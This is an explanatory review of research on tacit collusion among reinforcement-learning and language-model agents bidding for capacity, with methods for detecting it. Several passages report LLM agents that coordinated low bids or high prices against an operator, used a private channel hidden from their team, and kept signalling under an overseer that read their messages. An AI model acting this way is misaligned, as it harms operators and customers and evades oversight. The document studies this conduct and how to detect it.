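Operators rarely know how much capacity is worth to each user, but the Kelly mechanism lets them divide it anyway. Each user pays its bid in full and gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. A user that bids $3 when the others bid a total of $7 gets 30% of the capacity.

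Suppose two users each value the whole resource at 2 and half of it at 1. If one bids *x* and the other bids *y*, the first nets

2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Raising *x* slightly wins a larger share, worth 2*y*/(*x* + *y*)² per extra unit of money. The best response sets this value equal to the cost of 1, which gives *x* = √(2*y*) − *y*. The users are identical, so in the Nash equilibrium *x* = *y*. The condition becomes 2*x*/(4*x*²) = 1, so *x* = 0.5. Each user pays 0.5 for a half share worth 1 and nets 0.5.

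If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but nets 0.9. The operator's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

| Outcome | First user bids | Second user bids | First user nets | Second user nets | Operator collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users treat the price as fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both hold back | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
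| First user deviates | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Users who ignored their own effect on the price would each bid 1. At the Nash equilibrium they bid 0.5, because each knows that a higher bid raises the price of everything it buys. This reduction is an exercise of market power and needs no cooperation. Lowering bids further to 0.1 does require cooperation, because a user whose rival bids 0.1 would earn more in that round by bidding 0.35. If the rival then returned to bidding 0.5 permanently, deviating would be unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.43.

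Low bids create no value in this example. The users value the resource equally and always use all of it, so the total value is 2 in every row. The 0.8 that they gain by bidding less comes entirely from the operator. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use the same example but define social welfare as the sum of the agents' payoffs. That measure excludes the operator's loss, so it rises from 1.0 to 1.8 when both bids fall to 0.1.

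Yao and colleagues link the improvement to a known result that self-interested bidding under the Kelly mechanism can waste up to a quarter of the achievable value. But that waste occurs when users who value the resource differently get the wrong shares. Cutting every bid by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so it cannot recover any of the lost value.

### Simple learning rules compete

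Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study an infrastructure provider that repeatedly uses the Kelly mechanism to divide radio bandwidth among service providers. Each service provider wants to share its bandwidth fairly among its own customers, so each extra megahertz is worth less to it than the one before.

The researchers prove that bids converge to the Nash equilibrium when all agents play a best response to the previous round. They prove the same for two rules that gradually adjust bids towards higher profit, provided the agents' values differ only in scale. When agents in the simulations used different rules, the bids sometimes did not converge, but average payoffs stayed close to those at equilibrium.

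Under each of these rules, an agent observes the other agents' bids and calculates which bid would have earned it a higher payoff against them. None of the rules accounts for the possibility that a low bid today might lead a rival to bid low tomorrow, and this limitation happens to protect the operator.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues also cite an earlier result for users who, like the two in the example, value capacity in proportion to how much they receive. If every user's average regret shrinks to zero, each user's average payoff converges to the Nash payoff. Two such agents would average 0.5 each and could not sustain 0.9.

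### A prompt that recommends low bids

Language models can look further ahead. Yao and colleagues tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro model, running each in a separate session so that it could not read another agent's instructions or reasoning. When told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, without further advice, they changed their choices very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

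Agents bid low under a third set of instructions. They were told that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, the allocation would stay the same and costs would fall. Their stated goal was a low-bid state, and they were advised to bid well below the Nash level as a signal, match a rival's low bids and punish a rival that took advantage. Over three successive trials of ten rounds each, a pair of agents moved close to the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

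In one round, an agent bid 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2. It got a third of the resource but netted 0.57, more than the 0.5 it had earned at the Nash equilibrium. The agent kept its bid at 0.1 and predicted in its written reasoning that the rival would match this bid after seeing it, which would net each of them 0.9.

The third prompt gave the agents the whole strategy, including the punishment. The experiment therefore shows that language models can carry out this kind of collusion, but provides little evidence about whether they would discover it. The plain instruction to maximise total payoff is a fairer test of discovery, and it did not reliably produce restraint. Still, an owner could write a prompt like the third without contacting a competitor.

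Restraint also depended on what the agents could see. In games with more than two agents, they learned to cooperate when they could observe every bid, but behaved erratically and did not approach the joint optimum when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues find this surprising, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff, and suggest that the models have a built-in sense of fairness. A simpler explanation is that the total does not reveal which of several rivals bid high, so an agent cannot tell whether the others are cooperating or one of them is cheating.

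The researchers also tested a game in which agents choose how much to buy and the unit price equals the total quantity bought. Two agents that valued each unit at 15 started at the Nash quantity of 5 each and cut their purchases to 3.75 each by the fifth round. Each agent then earns 28.1 instead of 25, while the operator's revenue falls from 100 to 56. Unlike in the Kelly example, some capacity goes unsold, so the operator loses far more than the agents gain unless supplying less saves it money.

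In the sixth round, the researchers forced one agent to buy 5.625. The other responded by buying 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its immediate payoff, and returned to 3.75 after the first agent cut back. A punishment should produce this pattern, but the prompt for the bandwidth game had recommended punishment, and the agents may have had similar advice here.

Cooperation weakened in the ninth round and ended in the tenth, when agents had no future payoff to protect. It also broke down abruptly when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. A real operator sells capacity with no announced last round, which would help sustain cooperation, but its users are likely to differ more than the agents in most of these tests.

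### Low bids in auctions

An operator can also auction capacity in whole blocks. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, compared first-price and second-price auctions with online advertising in mind. They simulated two Q-learners with no memory of past auctions, which each valued an item at 1 and chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In theory, the two formats should give almost the same result. In a single second-price auction, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to bid 0.95. In a single first-price auction, that is also an equilibrium, as is both agents bidding 0.90.

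After a million auctions, the second-price format earned the auctioneer an average of 0.95 per item. The first-price format earned 0.24.

The difference arises after one agent outbids the other. Suppose both have been bidding 0.3 in a first-price auction and one moves to 0.4. It now wins every auction. The other earns nothing, so it tries new bids until it also reaches 0.4. Each then wins half the auctions, as before, but pays more. Their estimates of what a bid of 0.3 earns date from when both bid it, so it looks attractive again and they drift back. The process resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in the shared-pool game.

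In a first-price auction, a winning agent also learns to bid only just above its rival, which lowers bids further. It has no incentive to do this in a second-price auction, because its own bid does not affect what it pays.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation in two ways. First, they started agents in both auction formats at bids of 0.4 and let them experiment more. Bids climbed back to the competitive level in the second-price auction but stayed low in the first-price auction. They then gave agents an artificial tendency to try lower bids, and bids tended to settle below the Nash level in both formats.

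The agents stopped bidding low in the first-price auction when the auctioneer told them both the lowest bid that would have won, and they used this to update their estimates for every possible bid. If one agent bids 0.4, the other can calculate that a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing, so it revises its old estimate for 0.3. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched an advertising exchange to first-price auctions.

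### How robust are the low bids?

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the agents' settings. The original Q-learners started with very high estimated payoffs for every bid, a common way to encourage early experimentation. When the estimates started at zero and the agents kept exploring at a constant rate, bids converged to the Nash equilibrium. With the same exploration but high starting estimates, bids kept returning to low levels, so the difference came from the starting estimates.

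Bids also rose when the agents gave less weight to future rewards, when the two agents had different settings, or when more bidders took part. A Q-learner paired with Exp3, a bandit learner that randomises among bids and favours those that have earned high rewards, reached the Nash equilibrium after a longer period of learning. Most other pairings of common algorithms also reached it, though some Q-learners still ended up bidding below it when they faced UCB or a learner that usually picks the bid that looks best.

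Bichler and colleagues then let each agent's value for the item change at random between auctions, which is closer to real demand for capacity. Exp3 learners again bid roughly as equilibrium theory predicts. The low bids in the original experiment therefore seem to depend on a fairly specific combination of identical learners, stable values and optimistic starting estimates. In a 2025 review of algorithmic pricing, Bichler and colleagues also found little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

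Low auction revenue can have causes other than collusion among bidding programs. Some advertising exchanges reported losses after they switched to first-price auctions, possibly because advertising agents often maximise return on investment (profit divided by spending) instead of profit. Bichler and colleagues calculate that with two bidders, revenue can fall by 30% after the switch even if only one of them maximises return on investment and both play equilibrium strategies. A compute operator whose customers work to fixed budgets could have the same problem.

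### Permit bidders that learned to bid zero

Second-price auctions can also bring in very little money. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) simulated two oil refineries bidding for 15,000 pollution permits a day, in five second-price auctions of 3,000 each. The bidders were Q-learners that knew how many permits each refinery had won so far. If both always bid what the next 3,000 permits were worth to them, the auctioneer would collect $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit.

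When the researchers rewarded both agents for the refineries' combined profit, the price fell to zero. Both bid zero in the first auction, so the winner was decided by chance. The winner then bid zero again to let the other refinery take the second batch, and the remaining three auctions followed a fixed order. The agents never exchanged a message, but their shared reward makes them more like one company bidding under two names than like rivals that have learned to keep their bids low.

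Agents that pursued only their own profit are the better test of tacit collusion. They paid about $100 a permit, 87% less than with truthful bids. The low price resembles tacit collusion but may not be, because truthful bidding is a poor competitive benchmark when a refinery can profit from losing an early auction in a series.

The first refinery, for example, earns $2.3 million by winning the first batch. If it lets the other refinery win that batch, the other refinery will need the second batch much less and will bid only $2.4 million for it. The first refinery can then buy the second batch at that price and earn $6.0 million. Both refineries end up with the same number of permits as under truthful bidding. The first refinery earns $3.7 million more even though its rival bids truthfully throughout, so part of the fall in price probably comes from ordinary market power.

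Operators that sell bandwidth or computing time in successive batches would give buyers the same incentive whenever the first batch is worth much more to them than later ones.

### What is known about compute

No published study appears to directly show learning agents colluding over cloud, edge or GPU capacity, though existing work covers related questions.

Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount as spot instances and can take it back when they need it. *Economics of Spot Instance Service* (2023) describes the spot services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM as using an auction-like rule based on customers' maximum bids. But in 2017 Amazon stopped requiring customers to bid. When a provider sets the price itself, customers' agents can no longer lower it by bidding less than the capacity is worth to them, although they could still try to do so by buying less.

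The closest study is by Sowmya and Sundarraj, summarised in *On a Feedback Control-based Mechanism of Bidding for Cloud Spot Service* (2017). It treats spot bidding as a prisoner's dilemma between two bidders, in which both would do better by cooperating but each gains by competing. Sowmya and Sundarraj concluded from Amazon's price data that the major bidders were competing as if they would meet only once. They also proposed a cooperative strategy for repeated bidding. Because they designed this strategy themselves, their study shows that buyers of compute could gain from restraint but does not show whether software would learn it.

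Other research studies markets for language-model output, where computing is a major cost. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) proposes a second-price auction among companies that sell model responses, and warns that it may be vulnerable to collusion. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents trade translation work along a network, and each has to cover its own computing costs. In first-price auctions, an agent that was the only buyer cut its bid almost to the minimum. The agents that depended on its payment could no longer cover their costs, and the network collapsed. This is a case of market power rather than collusion, because the buyer acted alone.

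The auction experiments suggest that some compute markets are more exposed to tacit collusion than others. A large cloud region has many customers whose needs change from hour to hour, and the experiments in which bidders' values changed randomly give some reason to expect competitive bids there. A processor at the edge of a mobile network, close to its users, may serve only a few companies that bid against one another all day, which is much closer to the two-agent simulations in which low bids emerged.

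### Agents that negotiate for capacity

Telecoms researchers are building agents that negotiate over bandwidth and edge processors at the same time. The agents usually represent network slices, which are virtual networks that share equipment but have separate performance targets. In *Agoran* (2025), by Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, language-model agents for different stakeholders negotiate over offers that an optimiser prepares. A small model with 8 billion parameters achieved about 86% of GPT-4.1's negotiating quality and reached agreement in 5.2 seconds.

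In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 negotiations between two agents. One represented a network slice for high-speed data and the other a slice for urgent traffic with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds. The agents had five rounds of proposals to divide 100 MHz of bandwidth and 100 GHz of processing capacity. Each ran on a language model that fit on a single graphics card and typically responded in under 1.5 seconds. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026) uses a similar design with 60 MHz and 40 GHz.

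A more recent paper, *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, 2026), connects such agents to the interfaces that phone companies are adopting. It extends a shared platform design from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Operator groups that account for 80% of the world's mobile connections support the GSMA's wider programme of common interfaces. Once the agents agree, the system sends standard requests to reserve bandwidth and processing capacity. The researchers have tried the negotiation on one use case, in which two agents divided 550 megabits per second of bandwidth and the capacity of an edge processor.

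Neither Chergui and colleagues nor Carballo González and colleagues tested for collusion. Their agents did not pay for capacity, so they had no bids to hold down. The agents could still agree on a division that benefited both at the operator's expense, for example by each reserving more than it needed. Chergui and colleagues made one version of their agents keep a reserve against rare delays. Breaches of the 10-millisecond limit fell from 11 to none, but energy savings dropped from between 26% and 30% to mostly between 2% and 15%. An operator that saw only the reserved capacity would find it hard to distinguish this precaution from collusion.

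Carballo González and colleagues note that current versions of the platform lack billing interfaces, which they consider essential if agents are to handle commercial deals between operators. If these are added, agents could gain from keeping prices low, as in the Kelly example. They would also be exchanging proposals directly, so any collusion might no longer be tacit.

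## What changes when agents are trained or deployed as a team?

The negotiating agents in telecoms research cooperate because their designers want them to. Designers often train agents together to encourage cooperation, and in a market this can make high prices much easier to reach. The effect depends on whether the agents earn a common reward, follow a common policy (the rule that turns an agent's observations into an action), or learn from one another's data and then act alone.

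### Sharing a reward

Suppose a developer trains the two sellers from the earlier example to maximise their summed profit. If one sells *q* and the other sells *r*, each receives a reward of

(*q* + *r*)(1 − *q* − *r*)

Whatever *r* is, this is largest when *q* = 1/2 − *r*. The two sellers therefore sell a total of 1/2 at a price of 1/2, the collusive benchmark. They need no memory, patience or threat of punishment to reach it, because a seller gains nothing by taking profit from its partner. If sellers trained this way charge high prices, that shows only that the training worked. The refineries that learned to pay nothing for pollution permits had a combined reward of this kind.

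Sharing only part of the reward also has a large effect. If each seller's reward is its own profit plus half of the other's, each sells 2/7, the price is 0.43, and the collusion index is 0.82.

A common reward can lower prices if it includes users. Suppose the reward is the sellers' summed profit plus a weight *w* times the users' gain. Users gain *Q*²/2 when the sellers supply *Q* in total, so the reward is largest when

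*Q* = 1/(2 − *w*)

If *w* is 0, the sellers collude fully. If it is 1/2, they supply 2/3, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. If it is 1, they supply everything users want at a price of zero. A team of sellers can therefore serve users better than two independent rivals if the reward gives enough weight to users' gains.

A company that owns several batteries has an ordinary reason to train the batteries' agents on combined profit, and any resulting price rise comes from the company's own market power. The problem is different if a software provider trains its agents on the revenue of all its clients, because the reward then covers rival owners. The Australian battery study has no direct evidence that a provider did this.

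### Sharing a policy

Agents that share a policy can still have separate rewards, and the outcome then depends on how training changes the policy. Suppose both sellers share a policy of selling *q*. A developer who tries each value of *q* in both sellers at once maximises each seller's earnings, *q*(1 − 2*q*), and settles on the collusive quantity of 1/4. But if training estimates what one seller would earn by changing its quantity while the other's stays fixed, the policy settles at the Nash quantity of 1/3.

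Tran and Yu trained a forward-looking language model to play both firms in a pricing game, with each firm earning its own profit. The model learned to charge 0.50 over cost almost every time, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, and earned 1.05 times the Nash profit. A version rewarded only for the current round's profit charged about 0.47 over cost. The forward-looking model had learned a fixed markup, so when Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, it still added 0.50 and earned only 11% of the Nash profit.

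Sharing a network also had little effect on prices in the simulated British day-ahead market. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024), simulated firms earned substantially more with separate policies than with a shared one, because they could settle into different niches. A shared policy does not seem to cause collusion by itself.

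### A shared policy for cloud quotas

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Policy for Cloud Quota Management Problem* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a jointly trained system that Microsoft has used to manage computing capacity on a cloud platform. Each user has a quota, an upper limit on the capacity it may use. When any user asks for more, the same policy decides what share of the request to grant. The total quota can exceed the platform's real capacity because users rarely all reach their limits at once, and a second policy sets how large that excess may be.

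The system's reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the share of the platform's capacity that users are running
- fairness, which is higher when the users who get most of what they request are also those who run the most and have the best record of using their quota
- a penalty when a quota stops a user from running capacity it needs
- a penalty for granting more quota than the platform has available

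Cheng and colleagues divided the goals of utilisation and fairness between the two policies, then added a weighted part of each policy's reward to the other's. They tested the system in a simulation fitted to data from Microsoft's internal users. Utilisation averaged 83%, compared with 50% when a single agent made all the decisions using the same learning method. A benchmark policy with access to upcoming demand reached 87%. The fairness score also improved, from −883 to −374.

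These results were sensitive to the weights. Raising one of the two sharing weights from 1 to 5 improved the fairness score slightly, to −352, but utilisation fell to 10%. But adjusting the weights automatically did a little better than equal weights on both measures.

Microsoft used the system on an internal platform, where it replaced staff who had checked each request. The amount of quota that teams requested but did not use then fell significantly.

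The agents in this system act for the operator, and the reward contains no prices or payments, so they cannot profit by holding down bids. But the reward counts all the capacity that users run, whether or not they do anything useful with it, so a team could keep its reward high by leaving idle machines switched on.

### Sharing information during training

Agents that learn separately disrupt one another's learning, so many developers train them together and then let them act separately. During training, a neural network called a critic uses data from all the agents to estimate how good each action is. After training, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) recommends joint training because independent learners' prices can oscillate, whereas joint training tends to produce more coordinated strategies. This is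 a problem for experiments that test whether sellers coordinate without help, because the training itself may produce the coordination.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained their four generators this way. Each generator's reward was its own profit, so the training did not favor high prices by design, as a summed reward would. But the critics may have made punishment much easier to learn. Suppose one generator lowers its bid and a rival retaliates in the next round. The first generator's profit falls, but it cannot tell from the public prices which rival reacted. A critic that receives every bid can connect the loss to the retaliation.

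The generators used only their own records once training was over, so the experiment shows that they could punish a deviation without the critics' help. It does not establish that they would have independently learned to punish.

Some joint information is realistic. Companies in Australia can see their rivals' past bids, and an owner that trains its agent in a simulator can see everything its simulated rivals do. Neither source gives an owner access to the software its real rivals run.

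A clean test would train each generator using only the data its owner could obtain, then retrain it with joint information and compare the results. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not run this test. However, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of financial trading, suggests that agents can learn to punish without joint critics. It simulated pairs of independent agents that each had to sell a large holding within a fixed time. Selling quickly pushed the price down for both. The agents could see past prices and actions but had no shared reward or means of communication. All ten pairs learned to sell at a lower cost than the Nash benchmark.

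The researchers then forced one agent to deviate in a way that would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other agent punished the deviation by selling faster, at almost no loss to itself, and the deviator lost more than it could have gained.

### Training with the same partner

Even agents with separate rewards and information can adapt to each other if they always train together. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) measured this effect in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, using a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They randomly assigned Q-learning agents either to keep one partner throughout training or to change partners repeatedly. Keeping the same partner raised average profits during training by 27% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly levels, and the effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

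Punishment cannot fully explain why keeping the same partner raised prices. Prices still rose when rivals' prices were hidden and the agents had no way to send messages, so an agent could not react to a price cut. The effect lasted until the end of training when prices were hidden, but was no longer clear by then when they were visible. Arslan and colleagues suspect that the cause is the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. About half of the predictions Arslan and colleagues made to test this explanation were correct.

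A platform that matches buyers with sellers could change the pairings, but a grid operator has less choice because the same few power plants may compete in a region for decades.

A clean test should therefore also pair agents that did not train together. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, turned off learning in trained Q-learners and paired them with agents from other training runs. The agents no longer colluded and played roughly Nash strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same with a different list of prices. They also ruled out the simplest explanation, that the new partners were used to different prices. When they matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, the collusion index still fell to 0.138. Each agent had learned how to return to that price only with the partner it trained with.

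This is reassuring for markets where each company trains its software alone. However, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive a change of partner if each agent could see only its own last price, because the agent then had to learn a simpler pattern that worked with more partners. Companies that followed the same design advice could therefore make collusion more robust without training their agents together.

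Owners can also choose which trained agent to use. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models this choice as a game in which each owner picks a type of trained agent and how quickly it keeps adapting. When sellers had equal costs, every type of agent tested had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Among Q-learners, unequal costs and a shorter period of play each made collusion much less likely. Power plants usually differ in cost, so the unequal-cost result is probably more relevant to electricity.

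### When some team members serve themselves

Agents working on a common task can also collude against the rest of their team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents that divided software tickets, scheduled hospital patients and supplies, or arranged meetings. None of the tasks involved networks or power grids.

Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a formula *F* scores the team's decisions as a whole. The cost of collusion is how far the team falls short of the best it could do:

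loss = *F*(best joint decisions) − *F*(actual decisions)

Where the best decisions are unknown, the researchers compare the team with one that works normally. They also calculate each agent's regret. If the colluding agents have less regret than the others on average, the difference is their advantage.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a channel that the rest of the team could not read, but did not tell them to collude. Another language model rated the agents' conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

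Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but it did not reliably change what the agents did. Their advantage rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), and it rose in 11 models, about as many as chance would produce. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, their advantage rose in 15 models.

Some agents planned to collude but failed to act on the plan. A pair built on Kimi K2, for example, gained little even when it could choose tasks before everyone else, although better choices were available. The higher ratings may also partly reflect harmless conversation, because a score of 2 on one scale means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and an extra channel gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy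 from that of extra communication.

Collusive action did appear when the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times instead of 10, with the private-channel pair gaining a clear advantage. The researchers had picked this model because its first results looked suspicious, so this finding is weak evidence about the other models.

An agent's role made a large difference when the researchers told agents to collude. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reached their goals more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. An operator that lets an agent distribute bandwidth or computing capacity therefore has reason to watch that agent most closely. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against reliable records each reduced collusion significantly.

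### Language-model sellers that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that compete but can send each other messages. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one unit per round. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and set each price halfway between the two.

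The table gives average results for each version of the market. The last three rows come from sessions with a different mix of buyers, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
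| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |

Sellers that could exchange messages tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices, but they earned less on average because they sold less. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests roughly 80 sales without messages, 43 with them and 23 under pressure for profit, out of a possible 150. The profit estimates are imprecise, but these sellers were clearly not an effective cartel.

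The overseer read the sellers' messages and could limit the messages to a few characters if it found collusion. Prices fell, although some sellers kept trying to signal to each other. The overseer made almost no difference once the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down any seller that did not keep healthy profit margins. This threat may have raised prices without collusion, since it gave each seller its own reason to ask for more.

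Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as higher than the competitive level. That benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, because with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would allow everyone to trade. The rise from $87.71 to $90.52 could therefore simply mean that the sellers bargained harder.

Using the same model for every seller did not consistently raise prices. The mixed group's average price fell between those of the two single-model groups, and the differences were small compared with the variation between sessions.

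A larger experiment with newer models also found that mixing them does not reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested 11 combinations of four models, with 20 runs of each, in a pricing game where four sellers could not message each other. Markets with only Claude sellers captured 79% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

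Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini tended to raise collusion because Gemini opened with the highest price, while adding Claude tended to lower it because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Some differences between models can even help sellers collude, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found when a larger model led on price and a smaller one followed.

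In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more customers. A regulator looking only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that raised prices most. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and more capable models might respond differently when rivals undercut them.

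## How can collusion be told apart from market power?

Colluding sellers pass up sales that would have raised their immediate profit, while a seller that only uses its market power does not. An investigator can look for these missed sales, but they do not prove collusion, because an agent may have learned badly or its owner may have costs that the investigator cannot see. Market records alone cannot rule out those explanations, so the investigator may also need to test the agents or examine their code and training history.

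### Prices, profits and correlations

The quickest check on market records is to compare prices with an estimate of the competitive level. The one-shot Nash price is a better benchmark than cost, but calculating it requires every seller's costs and a model of demand, which outsiders rarely have.

Price and profit benchmarks can also disagree. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, simulated three or five sellers that learned with PPO or DQN. The competitive price was 1.01 and the monopoly price was 1.50, but the average price ended above 1.50. A price-based index would rate this as more than full collusion, even though the sellers would have earned more in total at the monopoly price. Hiding rivals' prices from the sellers made no significant difference, so retaliation is an unlikely cause of the high prices.

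A correlation screen measures whether sellers' bids move together. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou calculated one correlation for the level of generators' bids and another for changes in them. A high correlation often has an innocent explanation. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they all know that demand is higher. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) use this example to argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices.

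Correlation screens also miss some collusion. If two sellers each offer the collusive quantity in every round, their bids never move, so there is nothing to correlate. If two buyers take turns winning an auction, their bids move in opposite directions. The screens are more useful for finding sellers that may share software. In Australia, the timing of bid changes pointed to such sellers.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the price histories of two sellers. The test assumes that both use Q-learning and looks for signs that their owners chose the agents' settings collusively. If the two histories are noisy but similar, the result depends on whether the average price is near the bottom of the possible range. In a power market, the test could easily find collusion where there is none, because a full transmission line can keep prices far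 above the bottom of the range.

### The profit a seller gives up

A more direct measure is the best-response deviation gain, which Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used to choose markets for closer study:

deviation gain = (profit from the best response − actual profit) / actual profit

In the two-seller market, a seller at the collusive quantity of 1/4 earns 0.125. If its rival had not reacted, it could have earned 0.1406 by selling more, so it gives up 0.0156, or 12.5% of its profit. At the Nash equilibrium, a seller gives up nothing, even though the price is well above cost.

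| Each seller offers | Price | Each earns | Best response would earn | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (collusive) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.1406 | 12.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.1225 | 2.1% |
| 0.333 (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 12.5% |

The last row shows why the direction of the best response matters. Sellers that offer 0.40 also give up 12.5% of their profit, but because they compete too hard, and their best response would be to sell less. The measure is poor at detecting partial collusion. At 0.30 the sellers have a collusion index of 0.64, yet each gives up only 2.1% of its profit, which a small error in estimating costs could hide.

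Bichler and colleagues calculated a similar measure for 28 pairings of learning rules, adding together what the two sellers could have gained by deviating. The total exceeded 5% of monopoly profit in three pairings, the same three in which prices stayed above the competitive region. One of the three paired UCB with itself. Those agents learned only from their own profits, so they could not have been retaliating. A large deviation gain therefore shows that sellers are competing less hard than they profitably could, but it does not show why.

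A grid operator can calculate the gain from its own records, because it holds every bid and the program that clears the market. Eschenbaum's test of Australian batteries calculated the gain this way, then added a weight for the profits of rivals using the same software. As a check, Eschenbaum applied the method to batteries with the same owner, whose bids should give full weight to one another's profits, and found that they did.

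The measure also works for buyers, but the operator has to know how much they value capacity, because the same bids can give different deviation gains. In the Kelly example, if two users value the resource at 2 and each bids 0.1, each has a deviation gain of 34%. If they value it at only 0.4, bids of 0.1 are the Nash equilibrium and the deviation gain is zero.

### Regret audits

An investigator usually cannot rerun a market where sellers post prices, because nobody knows how much customers would have bought at other prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang designed an audit that estimates those quantities from the seller's own price experiments. In each round, the seller logs the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability that its software would have chosen each possible price. The auditor does not need the seller's code or its rivals' prices.

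Suppose the software chooses a price with 10% probability and sells 0.4 units when it does. The auditor divides 0.4 by 10% and records 4 units for that price, and records zero in rounds when the software chooses another price. Over many rounds, these entries average out to the quantity the seller would have sold per round at that price.

For each price the seller used, the auditor then calculates how much more the seller would have earned by switching to the best alternative every time it charged that price. The sum of these gains, averaged over all rounds, is the seller's calibrated regret. A seller whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero is making close to the best use of what it knows, and Hartline and colleagues treat it as non-collusive.

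A simpler measure compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned, but it misses some collusion. Suppose one seller can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30, and joins its rival in charging everyone else 0.66. If it could not recognise these customers, the competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. No single price would have earned the seller more than this strategy, so it has no regret by the simpler measure. But it has calibrated regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66.

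Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the simpler regret measure can fail even when neither seller has private information. One seller can steer a rival that uses a common type of learning rule towards high prices while both sellers pass the test. Prices cannot stay above the competitive equilibrium if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, but they can if only one does, so the audit has to cover every seller.

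The original audit works only if the seller posts every possible price at least some of the time. The 2025 version drops this condition. For each price the seller never tried, it makes the unfavourable assumption that sales would have been as high as at the next lower price the seller did try. A seller can therefore avoid some prices and still pass, provided its regret is low under that assumption.

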